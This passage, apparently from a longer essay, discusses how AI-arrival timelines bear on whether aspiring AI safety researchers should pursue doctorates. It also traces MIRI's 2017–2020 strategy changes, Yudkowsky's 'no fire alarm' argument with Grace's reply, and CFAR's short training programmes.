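| Growth of the field | 10% in 20 years, doctoral years worth nothing | 50% in 10 years, doctoral years worth nothing | 10% in 20 years, doctoral years worth half | 50% in 10 years, doctoral years worth half |
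|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.16 | 1.45 | 1.08 | 1.23 |
| 10% a year | 1.7 | 2.3 | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| 35% a year for 8 years, then none | 1.9 | 3.4 | 1.4 | 2.2 |
| 35% a year throughout | 4.6 | 6.3 | 2.8 | 3.7 |

The bottom row is an extreme case, since a field of 100 people that grew by 35 percent a year for 40 years would have about 16 million. In the more realistic row above it, a student with Karnofsky's timelines needs the doctorate to nearly double the value of her later years, almost entirely because the field is growing. For a student who sees an even chance of AI within 10 years, the doctorate has to more than triple that value, because the effect of the field's growth is multiplied by the effect of AI possibly arriving early.

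A doctorate could plausibly do that for someone who later sets the research direction for a whole team, but this seems much less likely for a typical student. Gleave reported that most of the industry groups he had spoken to slightly preferred hiring another researcher to hiring another engineer, but would rather have a great engineer than an average researcher.

How much the student loses by joining a larger field also depends on the growth model. In the direct-value model, if she knew that AI would arrive in 2040, she would have 17 years to work and the engineer would have 22, so each of her years would have to be worth only 1.3 times as much as the engineer's, however fast the field grew. But she doesn't know the date, and the doctorate would leave her no time to work on the problem if AI came within a few years, which is when the fewest people would have worked on it.

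### Why the choice may depend little on dates

The figures in the table all depend on how much the doctoral years are worth. If those years are worth as much as the engineer's first five, every figure becomes 1, and neither the arrival date nor the growth of the field is a reason to avoid a doctorate. 80,000 Hours' current career review, *AI safety technical research*, says the choice doesn't depend much on timelines, mainly because the doctoral years are valuable too. Doctoral students can do useful research, and people in any job spend the first couple of years learning the basics.

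Some researchers' comments from 2017 and 2018 support this. Amodei told a blogger that the most valuable safety research also helped with present-day problems, and that people could work on it like any other part of machine learning (jefftk 2017, *Conversation with Dario Amodei*). A student could therefore do it with an ordinary supervisor. The engineer may also contribute little in the early years. In 2018, about two years after joining OpenAI, Olsson said she didn't think her technical work had yet had much impact.

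But a doctoral student may not be able to do safety work well. Ziegler thought it was hard to learn research and AI safety at the same time, because the field had so few established methods. He and Olsson both thought it could be wise to learn research in another subject first, as Christiano had. A student who does that gains research skill but contributes little directly to safety during her doctorate, so the figures in the table's second and third columns are more accurate for her.

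80,000 Hours also argues that how well a doctorate suits a person matters more than when AI will arrive, since people differ widely in how much they achieve in a given role. Many students find doctorates isolating, and a bad supervisor can spoil one. 80,000 Hours is probably right about most individuals, but timelines still matter, because more of those who are undecided should take a job instead as the expected date gets closer.

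It also argues that uncertainty about when AI will arrive makes the delay from a doctorate matter less. If AI were certain to arrive in exactly 10 years, an engineer would get 10 years of work and a doctoral student five, so each of the student's years would have to be worth twice as much as the engineer's. With an even chance of arrival within 10 years, each would have to be worth only 1.45 times as much, because AI may come much later.

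Students can also leave if they learn that AI is closer than they thought. This can be easy, as it was for Ziegler, who left Stanford after two weeks. Olsson, however, stayed an extra year at New York University, partly because the university was less willing to grant leave. Leaving early limits the loss if the warning comes in time, but students will still have missed years of working in the field when it was smaller.

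Where a student works matters more if AI will arrive soon, because it will then probably resemble the largest systems of the day. Students at most universities have less access to these systems than engineers at the companies that build them. In 2017 Amodei was already advising people to join industrial laboratories, which had more computing power and had been winning the competition for researchers.

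### What the advice is now

80,000 Hours now advises people to choose based on the role they want. Nearly all research leads have doctorates, so someone who wants to direct research should probably get one, while someone who wants to build and test systems probably shouldn't. Anyone unsure should try a project or an internship first. Strong software engineers can apply for some jobs immediately, even without machine-learning experience. DeepMind's safety team has said it would probably interview someone who could reproduce a typical paper in a few hundred hours, which is close to Olsson's 200 hours.

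The path through a doctorate has become longer, because students often need publications to get into a good machine-learning program and may spend a year or two as research assistants to get them. Two years of that followed by a five-year doctorate takes seven years. For someone who sees an even chance of AI within 10 years, the two extra years raise the chance that AI arrives before they finish from 29 to 38 percent.

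According to a note added to Olsson's guide in February 2022, the need for engineers seemed even greater than in 2018, and they needed to know less about AI safety than the guide implied. But openings haven't kept up with the number of people who want them. In 2018 Ziegler expected his team to hire good people as fast as it could find them. The career review now warns that these jobs can be very hard to get because there are too few managers. Olsson had seen the start of this problem on her own team, which could have done more with more people able to train others.

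The 2018 advice focused on reinforcement learning, and Ziegler had only just begun applying his team's methods to language. He thought language models were "starting to get surprisingly good", but he also thought it didn't matter much which papers people practised on, because the skill carried over. He was probably right, and people who now follow the career review's suggestion to study language models still learn by reading papers and reimplementing them.

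Olsson and Ziegler said little about whether an engineer at a leading AI company might do harm by helping it build more powerful systems. Amodei had thought his safety work might speed up AI progress slightly, if at all. 80,000 Hours now calls the risk of doing harm the most important drawback of a career in technical safety research, and advises readers to think carefully before joining a leading AI company.

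None of them discussed the possibility that AI would take over much of the programming that research engineers do. By 2026 Todd and the forecasters he trusted took seriously the possibility that AI research would soon be automated. If that happens, engineering skill may lose its value sooner than the judgement needed to choose research directions. That would be a reason to get a doctorate, although students would also have less time to use that judgement, which would weaken the case for one.

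## How the Machine Intelligence Research Institute changed its plans in 2017 and 2018

MIRI, whose job offer Ziegler turned down in 2018, was also hiring programmers without doctorates. Its leaders, unlike most people who gave career advice in those years, had said publicly that they now expected AI sooner and were changing their plans partly for that reason.

MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy*, published in April 2017, explained the change. Senior staff now thought artificial general intelligence (AGI) was more likely to arrive early than they had before. AI research was attracting more money and talent, AGI had become the stated goal of leading laboratories, and the groups working towards it looked more profitable. Staff were also impressed by AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, which had gone from losing to the weakest professionals to beating the best within months. Because it had improved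 without a large conceptual advance, they lowered their estimate of how many breakthroughs AGI would need.

MIRI's researchers disagreed about when AGI would arrive. As a group, they still saw a "medium-to-high probability" that it would not arrive by 2035, but on average they thought it moderately more likely to come before then than they had a year or two earlier. If "medium-to-high" meant 50 to 80 percent, they saw a 20 to 50 percent chance of AGI within 18 years. Most of that range is above the 25 percent at which both of Cotton-Barratt's models favour preparing for early arrival. But the researchers published no exact figure, and outsiders couldn't tell how far their views had moved.

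### What the earlier date changed

MIRI's staff concluded that if AGI came soon, few new groups would have time to become important, so good relations with DeepMind, OpenAI and other existing groups mattered more. They also thought they should favour research that could pay off in time, and expect AGI to have more in common with the machine learning of 2017. They said they had already been moving in both directions for other reasons, and that the new estimate made them move faster. Nate Soares, MIRI's executive director, handed over some management and public communication to spend more time on research.

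In November 2018, Soares described the research in more detail in MIRI's *2018 Update*. He wrote that "haste is essential", though he and his colleagues were quite uncertain about the deadline. The table separates the reasons in the two posts that depended on the deadline from those that did not.

| Change | Reason linked to the arrival date | Other reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Closer ties with leading AI groups, less general outreach | Few new groups would matter before an early AGI | "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" had already led MIRI to favour closer collaboration |
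| New research directions | Some lines of research would take too long | The ideas dated from about 2015 and had begun to look promising |
| Hiring engineers | MIRI wanted the right people quickly | The new work could use good engineers of many backgrounds, and MIRI had more money |
| Keeping research private | Publishing might bring AGI closer, and explaining results took time | Researchers thought more freely in private, and unfinished ideas were of little use to others |
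| No field-building | None given directly | Many others were doing it, and MIRI's staff thought they were better at research |
| Higher spending | None given directly | More donations, more staff and higher running costs |

Soares's reasons for avoiding field-building differ from Cotton-Barratt's argument that AI arriving early favours direct research. He thought most work motivated by AGI safety was already partly outreach. He also thought researchers had to clear up some confusions before tackling others, so more people wouldn't necessarily speed things up. This is Ord's serial depth argument, which Soares used to justify a small group working intensely.

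MIRI planned to spend $2.1 million to $2.5 million in 2017, up from a budget of $1.75 million the year before. That December it passed the last of its fundraising targets and set a goal of hiring ten researchers over the next two years. It had added eight by the end of 2019. The belief that AI would arrive early may have made donors more generous, but the size of the expansion depended on how much they gave.

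### The new research directions

MIRI's earlier research, called agent foundations, was a mathematical study of how an ideal reasoner should think and make decisions, including when reasoning about itself. Soares said the new work had the same purpose, which he called "deconfusion", meaning reaching the point where researchers could think about a subject without repeatedly talking nonsense. For example, mathematicians in 1700 couldn't discuss infinity coherently, but an undergraduate can now, because later mathematicians worked out the right concepts.

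The new work involved writing software to test ideas quickly. MIRI wanted to replace gradient descent, which adjusts a neural network's settings step by step to reduce its errors, with a way of building AI that people could understand from the start. It also wanted to find parts of thinking that researchers could make transparent, and to experiment with harder safety problems than anyone had yet tried on a computer. MIRI had previously needed an unusual kind of mathematician, but a capable programmer could now contribute without a doctorate or research experience.

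This agenda fits awkwardly with the expectation that an early AGI would resemble existing systems. Soares answered that such an AGI would be too opaque to make safe, even if researchers made current methods much more reliable. But if AGI arrived early, MIRI would have very little time to invent an alternative and persuade developers to adopt it. The alternative wasn't meant to match machine learning on efficiency, speed of development or ease of use, so a company racing to build AGI would have had good reason to ignore it. Open Philanthropy's advisers had raised a similar doubt about MIRI's earlier mathematical work.

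### Why MIRI stopped publishing most of its research

In 2017 MIRI's staff decided to keep their exploratory work private at least until late that year, partly to avoid bringing AGI closer. In 2018 they extended this policy to most of their research, which they would publish only if they had a specific reason to.

MIRI kept research private partly to save time, since explaining half-formed ideas to outsiders would slow the researchers down. Another reason was that an insight into safe AI might also help people build more powerful AI, much as probability theory had contributed to machine learning. Soares noted that this danger was smaller if AGI was near, because a new theory would have little time to influence the systems that others were building. But MIRI's researchers disagreed about when AGI would arrive, and he didn't want a policy that was safe only if AGI came soon.

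Soares expected substantial drawbacks. MIRI would find it harder to recruit, raise money and get useful criticism, and other researchers couldn't build on its results. The loss of criticism was probably the most serious, because outsiders could no longer write the kind of favourable review that had helped MIRI win more money from Open Philanthropy in 2017.

### Yudkowsky's argument against waiting for a sign

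MIRI's leaders had changed their plans without any single event that settled when AI would arrive. In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (October 2017), Yudkowsky argued that other people would have to do the same.

Yudkowsky began with a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, in which students filled in a questionnaire while smoke entered the room. A student alone reported it 75 percent of the time. A student with two actors who ignored the smoke reported it only 10 percent of the time, and in five of eight groups of three real students, nobody did. If each of the three had independently had a 75 percent chance of reporting the smoke, at least one would have done so in 98 percent of groups. Yudkowsky concluded that people often hold back because they fear looking foolish. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door,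 but it makes leaving socially acceptable.

He predicted that AGI would have no equivalent. There might be plenty of smoke, but experts would dispute every sign until someone had built the thing itself. His historical examples were about how little even leading experts had foreseen:

- Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away. They flew in 1903.
- Enrico Fermi said in 1939 that he was 90 percent confident a chain reaction in uranium was impossible. He oversaw the first one three years later.
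- Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from atoms as "moonshine" in 1933, when splitting them was slow, laborious work.

Yudkowsky thought AI researchers made Rutherford's mistake when they judged the distance to AGI by how hard their own work felt. He argued that the tools would improve, and that a student in 2017 could do in a week what the whole field had struggled to do about five years earlier. He also described a conference panel at which most of the well-known researchers agreed that AGI was very far off. When he asked them for the least impressive thing they were confident AI couldn't do within two years, they went quiet, and only two offered an answer.

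These examples show that confident statements about distant dates carry little information. Suppose someone gives AGI a 20 percent chance of arriving within ten years, and experts would call it distant 90 percent of the time if it is that close and 99 percent of the time if it isn't. Hearing experts call it distant should then lower the chance only to about 18.5 percent. The examples don't raise the chance either, because Yudkowsky picked inventions that arrived soon after an expert had doubted them. He granted that people had also said "decades away" when it was true.

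One reader of the essay compared the situation to rolling a 20-sided die until it shows a 1. The player always expects 20 more rolls, even just before the last one. The analogy assumes the constant yearly chance discussed earlier with Karnofsky's forecast. With such a chance, nobody sees AGI coming, but it may still be a long way off, so the lack of warning alone isn't enough to decide how much to do now.

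Yudkowsky was right that waiting is a decision with consequences, but it can be a good one. Hanson's case for waiting, for example, doesn't depend on an alarm that everyone accepts. A funder could also decide in advance to double its spending when AI reached some milestone, even if no one else agreed that the milestone mattered. Another reader made a similar suggestion, noting that people obey fire alarms partly because they have practised. Yudkowsky's argument is strongest against people who want to wait but don't name a milestone. He told them to spend a couple of hours every six months devising the best safety plan they could and to publish it, however bad it was.

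He also pointed out that safety would probably no longer be neglected by the time everyone agreed AGI was near, which is a version of Cotton-Barratt's argument.

#### Grace's reply

Grace (2021), the lead author of the 2016 survey of AI researchers, answered Yudkowsky in *Beyond fire alarms*. She argued that people don't usually wait for one event before responding to a risk. Evidence accumulates, discussion grows, and braver people speak up first, which makes it easier for others to follow. So the lack of a fire alarm doesn't necessarily mean that everyone will act too late.

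A commenter objected that people had coordinated badly before COVID-19, the Challenger space shuttle disaster and the Chernobyl accident, and were still failing to stop global warming. These cases are good evidence that institutions can respond late, but weaker evidence that individuals do, since climate scientists worked on global warming for decades before governments did much about it. Yudkowsky's nuclear example is also partly encouraging, because the physicist Leo Szilard got Albert Einstein to sign a letter warning President Roosevelt about uranium bombs in August 1939, more than three years before Fermi's reactor ran.

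Later events support parts of both arguments. According to the online explainer *What is an "AGI fire alarm"?*, people had proposed chess, Go, passing a Turing test, making art and driving as signs that AGI was imminent. AI has now done all of these, and experts still disagree about when AGI will arrive, as Yudkowsky predicted. But the AI safety field grew rapidly after 2017 without any agreed signal, which is closer to what Grace described.

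### The Center for Applied Rationality and short training programmes

MIRI worked closely with the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a non-profit that ran workshops on clear thinking and shared some staff and office space with MIRI. In December 2016 CFAR announced that it would concentrate on AI safety and on reducing other threats to humanity's survival. It planned to aim its work at AI researchers and graduate students, effective altruists choosing careers, and people with a serious interest in reasoning.

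CFAR's founders didn't give an arrival date as a reason. The announcement says that AI safety was held back more by people's difficulty thinking well together than by a shortage of supporters. That problem would need fixing whether AGI came in ten years or fifty. Some readers who cared about AI safety wanted CFAR to stay neutral between causes, so that it would attract people whom an explicit focus on AI might put off. One worried that participants would feel more pressure to accept that AI safety was important without thinking it through. CFAR answered such concerns in a second post nine days after the first and kept its general workshops, partly because it needed the income.

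The two organisations then offered several quick ways into the field. MIRI helped run a summer fellows programme in 2017 (MIRI's *October 2017 Newsletter*, 2017), and took 30 fellows and six interns in 2018. With CFAR it ran "AI Risk for Computer Scientists", a four-and-a-half-day workshop for people a MIRI recruiter thought were probably good enough to hire. Open Philanthropy funded career-change stipends that paid people to study machine learning for three months. Programmes this short can still be useful if AGI comes too early for a new doctoral student to help.

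Soares presented the workshops and stipends as ways to join MIRI and said that it wanted to find the right people quickly, but he named no date for them either. He also insisted that MIRI wasn't doing field-building. This is hard to reconcile with the programmes, since the stipends were meant to help people move into AI safety in general and the workshops had a wider purpose than hiring.

### How the new research turned out

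By December 2019, MIRI's staff reported steady progress on the new directions but were disappointed with the concrete results. A year later, Soares wrote in MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) that the project he had been most excited about had "largely failed". Neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort, partly because they were moving too slowly given how soon they thought AGI might come and how hard the safety problem looked. In 2018, the same sense of a deadline had been a reason to hurry the research.

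Soares couldn't say whether MIRI had carried the research out badly, whether the problem was too hard, or whether the theory was wrong. Outsiders were even less able to tell because so much of the work was private. The failure also doesn't show that the original decision was a mistake, since long shots usually fail. In 2018 Soares had called it "very possible" that the research would succeed in time, but he gave no probability, so nobody can judge how surprising the failure was. MIRI spent slightly more than $7.4 million in 2020, over three times its 2017 budget, though some of that paid for moving staff during the pandemic.

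MIRI scaled the research back, according to its *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020). Some researchers left, some tried to rescue parts of the work, and others looked for new approaches. The older work on agent foundations continued, and the two public results from that year that MIRI's staff found most interesting were new mathematical frameworks for describing and modelling reasoners. MIRI's leaders were still pessimistic about most of the safety methods being pursued elsewhere, so they didn't simply switch to one of those.

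MIRI (2024) wrote that it mainly built communities from about 2006 to 2012, then worked on agent foundations and helped the wider field get started, and then pursued engineering-heavy research from 2017 to 2020. After several years of exploring other options, its leaders gave priority to policy and public communication, and called for an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than people. One commenter on the announcement considered whether research on copying human minds into computers should be an exception to putting all further effort into a pause, since it might offer a safer route if there was time to finish it.
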